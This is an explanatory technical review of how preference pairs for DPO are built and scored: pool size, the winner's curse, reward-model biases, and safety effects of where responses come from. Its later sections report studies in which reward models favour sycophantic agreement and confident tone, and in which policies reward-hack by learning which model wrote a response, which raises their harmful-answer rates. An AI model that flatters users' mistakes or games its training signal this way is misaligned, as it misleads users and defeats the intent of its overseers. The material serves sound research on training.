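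When a policy can write an enormous number of different responses, each with a tiny probability, the formula becomes simpler. Write u for the quantile of y's score, so that u = 0.9 means y beats 90% of the policy's responses, and write p for the small probability of y itself. Then F and F⁻ are both close to u, and

- P_best(y) ≈ N · u^(N−1) · p
- P_worst(y) ≈ N · (1 − u)^(N−1) · p.

In the ratio, N and p cancel, which leaves

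r(y) = (N − 1) · log( u / (1 − u) ).

The quantity log(u / (1 − u)) is the log-odds of the quantile. It is zero at the median and log 9, or about 2.2, at the 90th percentile. With N = 5, a response at the 90th percentile gets a reward of 4 × 2.2, or about 8.8, and one at the 10th percentile gets about −8.8.

The log-odds always increase with u, so the learned reward keeps the scorer's ranking. But it loses the scale of the scores, because u depends only on rank. Suppose the responses to one prompt all score between 7.9 and 8.1, while the responses to another range from 2 to 9. For both prompts, the response at the 90th percentile gets a reward 8.8 above the median, even though the difference in the first might be too small for a reader to notice.

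Because of the factor N − 1, larger pools produce stronger learned preferences. For example, responses at the 60th and 40th percentiles are both fairly ordinary, but the learned reward implies a 69% probability that the 60th-percentile response is better when N = 2, 96% when N = 5, and above 99.999% when N = 16.

Best-versus-worst pairs follow the formula only approximately, because both responses come from the same pool. The chosen response therefore always has the higher score, so a model that can represent any reward function could keep lowering its loss indefinitely by widening its margins. If the two responses came from independent pools, the rejected one would sometimes score higher, in one pair out of six when N = 2 but only one in 252 when N = 5. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for models with bounded rewards, the same-pool and independent versions converge exponentially fast as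 N grows. Their bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate how close the two versions are at N = 5.

### Stronger preferences, fewer kinds of comparison

In the same theory, the reward margin between any two responses grows in proportion to N, which makes their order easier to learn from few examples. But a larger N also makes the pairs more alike. The best and worst responses are on average at the 83rd and 17th percentiles in a pool of five, and at the 99.5th and 0.5th in a pool of 200. The data then contain almost no comparisons between, say, a mediocre response and a fairly good one. This reduces what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, which is how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test. In the simplified versions they analyse, connectivity can shrink exponentially as N grows.

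They conclude that the right N depends on the cost of labels. If labels are expensive, as with human annotators, each pair should be as useful as possible, so a larger pool is worth the extra generation. If an automatic scorer makes labels cheap, it is better to sample fewer responses per prompt and build more pairs.

A synthetic experiment showed the predicted trade-off. Larger pools gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat every larger pool size. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

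The results with real text were milder. The team sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treated a Skywork reward model as the ground truth, and trained a small reward model to reproduce its rankings. With N = 16, the small model needed 2,048 pairs to reach the accuracy that took 8,192 pairs with N = 2. However, the N = 2 dataset required only half as many generated responses, 16,384 instead of 32,768. The smaller pool never overtook the larger one in accuracy. The theory gives a reason why larger pools eventually stop being worth the extra responses, but this experiment didn't reproduce the outright decline that Xiao and colleagues found in trained policies.

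In the same experiment, using the worst response in the pool as the rejected one gave better accuracy than using a random one when there were few pairs, and about the same accuracy when there were many.

### From the ideal reward to the trained policy

The link to DPO comes from Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They show that if chosen and rejected responses are independent, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

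π_ref(y) · ( P_chosen(y) / P_rejected(y) )^(1/β),

where P_chosen and P_rejected are the probabilities of y appearing on each side of the pair. The result doesn't require annotators or scorers to follow the Bradley-Terry model. For pairs built from the best of one pool and the worst of another, the ratio is the one calculated above, and the ideal policy becomes proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( u / (1 − u) )^((N−1)/β).

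Pool size N and β affect the ideal policy only through the ratio (N − 1)/β. Going from five responses to 200 multiplies N − 1 by about 50, which has the same effect as dividing β by 50. A developer who enlarges the pool without changing β therefore also weakens the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference model.

Real training runs stop long before they reach this optimum. With β = 0.01, which Xiao and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the exponent is already 400 for a pool of five, and the ideal policy would almost always write its single best response. Still, they list one β for each model rather than one for each pool size, so a larger β might have prevented part of the decline.

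### The chosen response matters more than the rejected one

Pan and colleagues also varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not preference training. For each prompt, they collected five responses from various models, ranked them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, and labelled them best, high, medium, low and worst. With UltraFeedback prompts, the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

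| What changed | Pairs (chosen/rejected) | Win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the rejected response | best/high, best/medium, best/low, best/worst | 33.6%, 34.2%, 34.5%, 36.5% |
| Only the chosen response | low/worst, medium/worst, high/worst, best/worst | 25.8%, 26.7%, 30.9%, 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response from low to best added almost 11 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst added about 3. A second dataset, built from Open Assistant prompts, showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

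Both changes also alter the reward margin, so the team ran another comparison to separate margin from quality. Increasing the average margin from 1.9 to 3.5 points while keeping the same chosen responses raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. Using better chosen responses had a larger effect, raising the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% with the margin held at roughly 3.5. A wide margin therefore seems to help mostly because developers get it by choosing very good responses. However, the team measured quality by the reward model's score, so the experiment doesn't separate real quality from other traits that the model scores highly.

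This fits the 400-response results, where the chosen response also had to be near the top while the rejected response could vary widely. The two studies seem to disagree about the worst response, which was the best rejected choice for Pan and colleagues but a bad one for Xiao and colleagues. The most likely reason is pool size, because the worst of five responses is an ordinary weak one, while the worst of 200 or 400 is an oddity. Xiao and colleagues also got good results from pairing the best response with the worst when they sampled only five.

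The two studies also differ in how much worse narrow pairs performed. In the first, best over high did only about 3 points worse than best over worst, whereas in the second, μ + 2σ over μ + σ did more than 13 points worse than the best pairing. The first study's responses came from different models, so even two good ones may have differed in ways the policy could learn from. Two good responses from the same model are probably much more alike.

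Pan and colleagues extend their argument to the case where the chosen responses are fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones during training. They calculate that DPO with a small β then behaves almost like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached 37.6% and plain fine-tuning reached 35.8%. The gain of about two points is small given the extra work of generating rejected responses throughout training.

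### Differences that have nothing to do with quality

Neither the score of the chosen response nor the margin takes account of what else separates the two texts. A chosen response may be more accurate than the rejected one and also longer, more formal and full of bullet points, and DPO raises the probability of all of it. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, propose a measure that divides the reward margin by the total difference between the responses:

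DCRM = ( σ(margin) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability difference + 1 ).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, not a standard deviation. The edit distance is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other. The log-probability difference is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model. A pair gets a high value if a small change in the text comes with a large improvement in score.

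In the bread example from the previous section, response C beat response E by 5.4 points but was 3.5 times as long, while D beat B by 2.2 points at a similar length. Suppose C and E have an edit distance of 190 and a log-probability difference of 60, and D and B have 110 and 30. Then C over E scores 0.495 / 251, or 0.0020, and D over B scores 0.400 / 141, or 0.0028. D and B, the pair that passed the length filter, score higher here without a separate rule about length.

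The sigmoid makes the result depend on the scorer's scale. On this ten-point scale, a margin of 5 counts for hardly more than a margin of 3. With ArmoRM, which Huang and Goyal used, typical margins were only a few hundredths of a point, where the sigmoid is almost a straight line. Switching scorers could therefore change which pairs rank highest, even if both scorers put the responses in the same order.

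Huang and Goyal trained three models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on datasets with different average DCRM values. The correlation between a dataset's DCRM and the improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the reward margin alone. The correlation for DCRM was 0.49 on Arena-Hard and 0.20 on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversations. The datasets also differed in which models had written the responses, so the correlation alone can't show that the distances caused the improvement.

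A more direct test kept the pool fixed and changed only the pairing. From five responses per prompt, the researchers selected the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the pair with the widest margin. This raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, trained on its own responses, and from 27.0% to 28.1% for Gemma-2B. The rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed at 22.4%. Gains were somewhat larger in some pools with responses from other models.

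The measure needed the reward margin. Selecting the most similar pair without considering the margin lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat to 14.8%. Removing the edit distance instead gave 24.0%, better than the full formula, so there is little reason to rely on the exact form of the denominator. The results from large pools support the broader point that the pair with the widest margin isn't always the best.

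### When to stop sampling

All the rules so far use the same number of responses for every prompt. *BEACON* lets the number vary. It is designed mainly for choosing one good answer for a user, but people building preference data also have to decide how many responses to sample. If the responses to a prompt all score about the same, drawing more is unlikely to produce a much better one.

The method assumes that the scores for a prompt are normally distributed with an unknown mean and spread. It draws three responses, estimates both quantities, and then decides after each further response whether to continue. Write z for the best score so far, μ and s for the current estimates of mean and spread, and c for the cost of one more response in score points. *BEACON* continues as long as

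h( (z − μ) / s ) > c / s.

The function h gives the value of continuing to sample when the best response so far is z above the mean. Developers calculate it in advance and store it in a table. It falls as z rises, so a high-scoring early response ends the search. A larger spread lowers the right-hand side and makes further sampling worthwhile.

Stopping early sacrifices little reward because the expected gain from another draw shrinks as the best response improves. If rewards are normally distributed and the best response so far is one standard deviation above the mean, one more draw improves it by 0.083 standard deviations on average. If it is two standard deviations above, the expected improvement is 0.0085, about a tenth as much.

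On AlpacaEval with Qwen2.5-7B, the method drew 7.8 responses on average and had a win rate of 33.5%, against 36.0% for always sampling 32 responses and keeping the best. With Llama-3.2-3B, it drew 14.5 on average and had a win rate of 23.5%, against 25.0%. Both approaches used the same reward model. These win rates are for the selected responses, not for policies trained on the selected data.

The rule is incomplete for preference pairs because it accounts for only the best response, not the worst. In practice this may do little harm. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of eight is expected to be 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, well within the range where Xiao and colleagues found that rejected responses worked. When sampling stops because a prompt's scores are all close together, the resulting pair will often have too small a margin, and a margin filter can then discard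 it.

### Whether this carries over to safety

Most of these results come from LLM judges that compare answers to ordinary requests, with AlpacaEval as the common test. The studies also test mathematics, knowledge and instruction following, but a higher score on any of these tests doesn't show that a policy is better at withholding help with harmful requests.

Pukdee and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a safety test, using PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of responses that annotators labelled for harmlessness. They varied how often responses of different quality appeared in pools of four, then trained reward models on the best response paired with a random other one. Adding more low-scored responses improved accuracy the most, and adding more high-scored responses reduced it substantially. They argue that this happens because a safety scorer has to separate harmful from acceptable responses,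 which it learns better when the pool contains many flawed responses in between. They measured the reward models' accuracy and didn't train a policy.

The advice on rejected responses also may not apply unchanged to harmful requests. It assumes that scores have a single peak, but responses to these requests can fall into two groups, refusals and answers that help. Suppose a policy refuses 95% of the time, and the scorer gives every refusal 1 and every harmful answer 0. The mean is 0.95 and the standard deviation 0.22, so μ − 2σ is 0.51. The nearest response is a refusal, so the pair would contain two refusals. Rejecting the worst of five responses does only a little better, because 77% of random groups of five contain no harmful answer. Pairing the best and worst of 200 would almost always include one. On such prompts, the lowest-scored response may be the one the policy needs to learn from,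 provided the scorer has correctly identified it as harmful.

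## How much of a top score is real quality?

Usually only part of a top score reflects real quality. The top-scoring response in a pool is probably better than average, but the reward model has probably overrated it too. How much this harms preference data depends on the kind of error. Random errors matter less when a developer pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, because the two also tend to be far apart in quality. If the reward model favours the wrong responses on some class of prompts, this pairing makes the labels for those prompts less accurate. Rare but very large errors do little damage in small pools but can determine which responses are picked from large ones.

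### The winner's curse

Suppose a score is a response's true quality plus a random error. The top response may have scored highest because it is good, because its error was large and positive, or both. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A larger pool gives more chances for a large positive error.

The simplest model assumes that quality and score are jointly normal across the policy's responses to a prompt, with correlation ρ. Measure each one in its own standard deviations from its own mean. A response with score z then has an expected quality of ρz. If κ_N is the expected top score among N responses, then

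- expected quality of the top-scoring response = ρ · κ_N
- expected overstatement = (1 − ρ) · κ_N.

The values of ρ in this section are illustrative, not measured. With ρ = 0.7 and five responses, the top response scores 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, but its quality is only 0.81 above. With 200 responses, the figures are 2.75 and 1.92. A larger pool increases both the real gain in quality and the amount by which the score overstates it.

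Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same result in the score's own units. They study systems in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite that does better on a small test. If s² is the variance of the candidates' true quality and e² the variance of the independent errors, the best-measured candidate's lead over the average candidate shrinks to

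true lead = h² × measured lead, where h² = s² / (s² + e²).

In the simple model, h² equals ρ², so with ρ = 0.7 only 49% of a lead in score points is real. This agrees with the 70% above because the errors spread the scores out, so one standard deviation of score covers 1.43 times as many points as one standard deviation of quality.

Hu and Tang also allow for an error that all candidates share. Such an error can't change which candidate wins.

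### How often the label is wrong

A preference pair needs only the right order. If a developer draws two responses at random and the scorer orders them, the probability of a wrong label is arccos(ρ)/π, or about 25% when ρ = 0.7. For two responses whose scores are d standard deviations apart, it is

P(wrong label) = Φ( −ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The best and worst of five are 2.33 standard deviations apart on average, and at that distance the formula gives about 5%. The table repeats the calculation for other pools and scorers.

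| Pair | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random responses | 25% | 40% | 56% |
| Best and worst of 5 | 5% | 30% | 63% |
| Best and worst of 16 | 0.7% | 22% | 69% |
| Best and worst of 200 | under 0.1% | 11% | 79% |

Every row except the first uses the average score gap for its pool size. The gap varies across real pools, and narrow gaps add more errors than wide ones remove. Averaging over all pools of five raises the 5% to about 8%.

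If the scorer's errors are purely random, even a weak scorer labels most pairs correctly when the pool is large enough. Correctly labeled pairs can still be poor training data. Xiao and colleagues, for example, got worse policies when they took pairs from the extremes of very large pools.

In the limiting case, the scores are pure noise. *Majority of the Bests* (2025), a paper on selecting answers, adds random noise to a perfect scorer. When the noise is much larger than the signal, the best-of-N answer is correct exactly as often as a single answer from the base model. In preference data, such a scorer would mislabel half the pairs, whatever the pool size. The policy would learn nothing useful about quality from those labels, but they wouldn't consistently push it towards bad responses.

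### Do stricter acceptance rules help?

Hu and Tang measured the winner's curse in small Qwen models. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instruction, and the system scored them on a fixed set of test questions. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, keeps the best version if it beats the current one. The final instruction's score exceeded its accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 points when the test set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

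An acceptance threshold increases the overstatement in the scores that pass it. For example, a rewrite that truly lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error has a 16% chance of looking like an improvement. When it does, the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the measured gain averages about half a standard deviation even though accuracy fell.

The team therefore tried stricter rules. One chose the winner on half the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Another required the measured gain to exceed a threshold, which for independent errors is

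−μ · e² / s²,

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite. If the average rewrite costs two points and the error variance is four times the variance in true effects, a rewrite has to show a gain of more than eight points.

Neither rule improved complete runs. With 16 questions, the threshold rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and the split-half rule 1.6 points below, though neither difference is statistically clear. A conventional significance test did much worse on one task, losing 7 points for one model and 12 for another. Calibrated thresholds improved single decisions on fresh questions, but over a whole run the stricter rules could reject real improvements.

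A preference pair has no current version to keep by default. Before scoring, two responses from the same policy are equally likely to be the better one, so μ and the threshold are both zero. If errors are random, the higher-scored response is more likely to be better, however small the margin. Requiring a minimum margin discards doubtful labels but doesn't correct them.

A larger test set reduced the overstatement in this study, but reward models have no direct equivalent. Scoring the same response again normally returns the same score, with the same error. Sampling more responses gives the developer a better choice, but it does not make each response's score more accurate.

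### When the scorer prefers the worse response

The last column of the table shows a scorer whose scores correlate slightly negatively with quality on some class of prompts (ρ = −0.2). With random pairs, 56% of the labels are wrong, which is close to a coin toss. Pairing the best and worst of five responses raises the share to 63%, and of sixteen to 69%, because extreme selection removes some of the randomness that had kept other labels right. Requiring a minimum margin also raises the share, since a wider score gap on these prompts makes a wrong label more likely.

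Reward models can score responses higher for agreeing with a user's mistaken belief than for correcting it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took factual questions and either added a wrong suggestion from the user or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the responses that agreed had the higher average score.

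The team then applied best-of-N to an ordinary instruction-tuned model, without telling it to agree or disagree. A larger N made the selected answer agree with the user's mistake more often on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less often on the other prompts.

Shapira and colleagues also prove a general formula for how best-of-N changes the frequency of any trait. Let g be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let u be the quantile of a response's score. The frequency changes by

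N · Cov(g, u^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance over the policy's responses to the prompt. As N grows, u^(N−1) approaches zero for all but the highest-scored responses. What matters in a large pool is whether the trait is over-represented at the very top, even if responses with it score lower on average.

Newer reward models still sometimes favor agreement with a user's mistake. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, using only questions they could judge correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave the higher score to agreeing with it in 24 to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

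An average over all prompts can hide such a class. If ρ is 0.7 on 90% of prompts and −0.2 on the other 10%, overall accuracy on random pairs is 72%, compared with 75% without the bad class. A developer could easily attribute the difference to harder questions.

If the developer now pairs the best and worst of sixteen responses, the overall share of wrong labels falls from 28% to about 8%, but the share within the bad class rises from 56% to 69%. That class now accounts for roughly nine in ten of all wrong labels, up from one in five. Nearly all the remaining errors are in the same direction, so the policy can learn them as a rule.

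Harmful requests could form a class of this kind, and a later section looks at accuracy on them separately.

### Length, formatting and confidence

A scorer can also favour features that have little to do with quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment on quantum superposition. A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48. A copy that replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", which is wrong, got 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong answer got 4.66. Best-versus-worst pairing would make the long wrong answer the chosen response and the short wrong answer the rejected one. The pair would exclude the correct answer, and the policy would learn from it only to add a clause.

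The benchmark includes every right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. It compares right and wrong answers in every combination of styles. A leading Skywork reward model of the time averaged 70.1% accuracy, but this fell to 46.6%, below random guessing, when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. Comparisons in which the style favoured the correct answer raised the average.

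Those results are from 2024, and developers have since trained reward models not to favor long responses. Fein and colleagues found that some now err in the opposite direction. They used school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a short correct answer of about 171 words and a long correct answer of about 477 words. An older reward model performed close to chance when the correct answer was short, but usually scored the correct answer higher when it was long. Several newer models did worse with the long correct answer and sometimes scored the shorter wrong one higher. Chosen responses might therefore be too short as well as too long, and a limit on the length ratio guards against both.

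Reward models' bias toward a confident tone is a more consistent problem. When the team put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Between two wrong answers, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. Training a policy on such labels would encourage it to stop expressing doubt, even when doubt is appropriate.

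Even a weak preference matters, because it affects every pair in the same direction and so doesn't cancel out over 100,000 pairs, as random errors largely do. In pools of 64 responses to general requests, Fein and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of 0.10 between a response's score and its length. If the correlation were +0.10 and both quantities were normally distributed, the chosen response would be the longer one in about 57% of pairs from pools of five and 63% of pairs from pools of 64. Some of the correlation may reflect real quality, since a fuller answer is sometimes better.

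Removing one preference can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. Responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

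A benchmark with a fixed set of responses may not detect this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on such a benchmark can't be used to distinguish a bias that has disappeared from one that has moved to another feature, even if the true quality of every response is known. The difference appears only in what the policy writes after training. Their experiment didn't use DPO pairs, so it isn't direct evidence about length filters. Still, two responses of equal length can differ in confidence, and a length filter would keep that pair.

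### Rare responses with very large errors

The normal model makes huge errors almost impossible, but real scorers may have blind spots, such as an odd format or a phrase that earns a very high score regardless of content. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses hit a blind spot and outscore everything else. A pool of five contains such a response 5% of the time, a pool of 16 about 15%, a pool of 64 about 47% and a pool of 200 about 87%. When the pool contains one, it becomes the chosen response. But only 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the blind spot barely changes the scorer's accuracy on ordinary comparisons.

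*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how different kinds of error affect best-of-N, assuming that quality has an upper limit.

| Errors | Quality of the selected response as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps rising towards the best possible |
| Laplace (large errors are more common) | Rises, then levels off below the best possible |
| Heavy-tailed (occasional enormous errors) | Can rise at first, but returns to the policy's average |
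| Normal, but largest for poor responses | Can fall below the policy's average |

The results differ because a normally distributed error is so unlikely to be enormous that an extreme score almost certainly also required high quality, whereas a heavy-tailed error can produce an extreme score alone, so the score stops carrying information about quality. The last row is the most troubling because the scorer can still do well on the usual accuracy test. In one simulation where best-of-N declined, the scorer still ordered 82.8% of pairs correctly.

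These results are about the chosen response, but the same reasoning applies in reverse to the rejected one. A blind spot in the reward model can lead it to score a good response so low that the response is picked as the rejected one.

Gui and colleagues measured how common the problem is using public data with 32 responses per prompt and known correct answers. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, including mathematics, science questions and programming. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as accurate as the average response. The six exceptions were all on one set of Python programming problems. For one reward model, accuracy was highest when picking the best of two responses and had fallen 5.9 points by the best of 32. For three others, selecting by score at all was less accurate than taking a response at random. These included a 340-billion-parameter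 model from NVIDIA, whose best-of-32 choices were 7.6 points less accurate than random ones.

Serious failure at the top of the ranking was therefore uncommon in pools of up to 32, at least on tasks with checkable answers, but larger pools could behave differently. A fault that affects only the top fraction δ of responses has little effect until the pool has around 1/δ responses, so a fault affecting the top one in 200 would hardly show in a pool of 32. In the simulations, the mildest heavy-tailed errors still looked safe at 512 responses, although in theory quality must eventually fall.

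## Does it matter which models supplied the responses?

The source of the responses seems to matter little on tests of general knowledge, but it can matter a great deal for safety. In the most direct comparison, policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the fewest harmful answers after training on pairs of their own responses. They gave by far the most when the chosen response always came from another source and the rejected one always came from the policy. When a reward model picked both responses from a mixed pool, the number of harmful answers was in between, and much of the remaining difference from training on the policy's own responses could be chance.

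### What a mixed pool adds

A pool that includes stronger models usually has a better top response. Suppose the policy's responses to a prompt have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a stronger model's responses have an average of 1 and the same standard deviation. The best of five policy responses scores 1.16 on average. If four of the five come from the stronger model, the average rises to a little over 2. Using several models also makes the pool more varied, because their responses differ in the knowledge they contain and how they explain it.

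The top response matters because it limits what DPO can teach. The ideal DPO policy, as an earlier section explained, is proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( P_chosen(y) / P_rejected(y) )^(1/β).

If the rejected responses are random samples from the reference model, P_rejected equals π_ref. With β = 1 the two cancel, so the ideal policy is P_chosen, the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Pan and colleagues conclude that the policy is unlikely to become much better than its chosen responses. By this argument, taking the chosen responses from a stronger model is an easy way to raise that limit.

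Self-generated pairs can also lose contrast over repeated rounds. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) examines this problem in a method where one model writes the responses, judges them, and trains on the best and worst. As the model improves, its worst responses improve along with its best, so each round provides a weaker training signal for DPO. The paper proposes taking the chosen and rejected responses from different stages of the model's training. The Olmo 3 team had a similar problem when all its response models became good, and solved it by adding weak ones.

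### What the policy's own responses add

DPO changes behaviour most directly when the policy might have written both responses. Suppose the policy starts half its answers to harmful requests with "Sure". If the rejected response also starts with "Sure", training targets something the policy does. If the rejected response came from another model and starts with a phrase the policy never uses, making that phrase less likely corrects nothing unless the effect generalises to other wording. The loss treats the two cases alike because it measures changes as ratios, so halving a probability of one in two counts as much as halving a probability of one in a million.

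According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the logarithm also gives the rejected response a disproportionate influence. Lowering a probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changes the log-ratio as much as raising it from 0.2 to 0.4, though the increase is twice as large. Training can therefore reduce the loss mainly by making the rejected response less likely. If the chosen response also becomes less likely, other responses must become more likely, and a developer who never sampled from the policy has no record of what those look like.

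Developers usually collect preferences before training and then leave them unchanged. Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *SERA* that the policy can learn accidental regularities in such data instead of the preference the annotators meant to express. When one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the difference between the two models is one such regularity.

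### Six policies and seven kinds of pair

*More is Less* (Conference on Language Modeling, 2025) compares the options directly. The team took six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families and fine-tuned each on 50,000 general examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 safety examples from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then used several methods to build sets of 10,000 preference pairs each, and trained every model on each set with DPO, using β = 0.1 and three passes through the data.

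In three of the conditions, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool:

- several responses from the policy itself
- responses from all six target models, including the policy
- responses from eleven models: those six, four larger open models and GPT-4o.

Three other conditions paired responses directly, without a scorer. The rejected response was always the policy's own, and the chosen response came from GPT-4o, a larger open model, or the original dataset, where annotators had preferred it to an alternative. The last condition used the dataset's original pairs with their human labels.

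For the general comparison, the team built the pairs from UltraFeedback prompts and tested the policies on five standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. Each model's averages differed by at most two points across methods, and Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 63% with every method. According to the abstract, multi-model data improves general performance, but these averages don't show an improvement.

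On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, pairing GPT-4o's responses with the policy's own did better than using the policy's responses alone for all six models, by 4 to 11 points. Small losses on other benchmarks mostly cancelled out this gain in the average. None of the five benchmarks measures how well a model writes a full answer to a user's request, which is where improving the chosen response would be most likely to help. A Stanford student project, *Scaling DPO with Synthetic Preferences for Instruction Following Language Models*, did evaluate written answers. Pairs that a reward model selected from a 0.5-billion-parameter model's responses nearly matched human-labelled data, but the project is too small to be conclusive.

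The safety results differ far more. The team built new pairs from 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, retrained the models, and gave them 100 harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set. GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, which is also the number of successful attacks, since there were 100 instructions.

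| Policy | Own pool | Six-model pool | Eleven-model pool | Human-labelled pairs | Dataset's chosen vs own | GPT-4o vs own | Larger model vs own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 22 | 51 | 53 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 27 | 64 | 56 | 50 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 31 | 30 | 33 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 25 | 56 | 52 | 62 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 35 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
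| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 41 | 68 | 66 | 68 |
| Average | 14 | 28 | 22 | 26 | 57 | 54 | 55 |

The self-generated pool has the lowest rate in every row, and direct pairing has the three highest rates. The team repeated the experiment with harmful prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset, and reached the same conclusion.

The columns for human-labelled pairs and for the dataset's chosen responses use the same chosen responses. Replacing the dataset's rejected responses with the policy's own raised the average attack success rate from 26% to 57%. A stronger model's style can't explain the increase, since no stronger model was involved. The policy's unfamiliarity with the text can't explain it either, because the human-labelled pairs contain nothing the policy wrote and still did much better. The harm seems to come from the combination of chosen and rejected responses in each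 pair.

### Learning who wrote the response

The team's explanation is that the policy learns to recognise which model wrote each response instead of what makes a response safer. The team considers this reward hacking because the policy lowers its training loss without learning the intended behaviour.

Suppose, for example, that GPT-4o refuses 90% of a set of harmful requests and the policy refuses 60%. A developer pairs one response from each and always marks GPT-4o's as chosen.

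| GPT-4o (chosen) | Policy (rejected) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Complies | 36% |
| Refuses | Refuses | 54% |
| Complies | Complies | 4% |
| Complies | Refuses | 6% |

Only 36% of the pairs train the policy to refuse, and 6% train it to comply. In the other 58%, both responses refuse or both comply, so they differ in some other way, perhaps in phrasing. In every pair, the chosen response is the one that sounds like GPT-4o, so the policy can reach a very low loss by learning to prefer that style. In addition, 54% of the pairs train the policy away from its own way of refusing.

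Now suppose the developer samples five responses from the policy and a scorer correctly ranks refusals above harmful answers. About 91% of such pools contain both kinds, so the same share of pairs contrast a refusal with a harmful answer. The same model wrote both responses in each pair, so authorship doesn't predict the label.

Using a reward model on a mixed pool falls between these two cases. If one strong model supplies 60% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones, and the two sources in each pair are independent, exactly one response comes from that model in 59% of pairs. That response is the chosen one in 97% of those pairs, so the source model is still a useful shortcut for the policy, though no longer a perfect one.

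The example also shows that the experiment changed two things at once. The directly paired responses came from more than one model, and no scorer was used to find a safe response and a harmful one. The missing scorer could explain some of the 40-point gap between direct pairing and the self-generated pool. The team describes versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model conditions in which a reward model picks the best and worst responses, but its full safety table contains no results for them.

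### The loss curves and the classifier

The team supports its explanation with two measurements. With GPT-4o's responses as chosen and the policy's own as rejected, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within a few training steps and stayed there. With self-generated pairs, it fell slowly and remained relatively high.

The team also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. It adds up a response's weighted features to produce a score, where a score near 1 indicates a chosen response and a score near 0 a rejected one. The scores for the GPT-4o pairs clustered at the two ends with almost no overlap, while those for the self-generated pairs overlapped considerably.

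Both measurements show that the chosen and rejected responses in the GPT-4o pairs were easy to tell apart, but not why. A dataset in which every chosen response refused and every rejected one gave harmful instructions might be just as easy for a linear classifier, and would be good training data. Showing that the classifier relied on authorship would require testing it on pairs in which the policy wrote the safer response, such as a refusal by the policy paired with a harmful answer from GPT-4o.

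The team plotted the classifier's loss against attack success for all six models and found the lowest attack success at moderate separability. They argue that very separable pairs encourage shortcuts, while pairs that are nearly impossible to tell apart contain too little information about safety or even have contradictory labels. This is plausible, but the datasets also differ in who wrote the responses, whether a scorer chose them, and how good they are. Developers therefore can't use the plot to set a target value for separability, and a dataset with moderate separability could still have poor labels.

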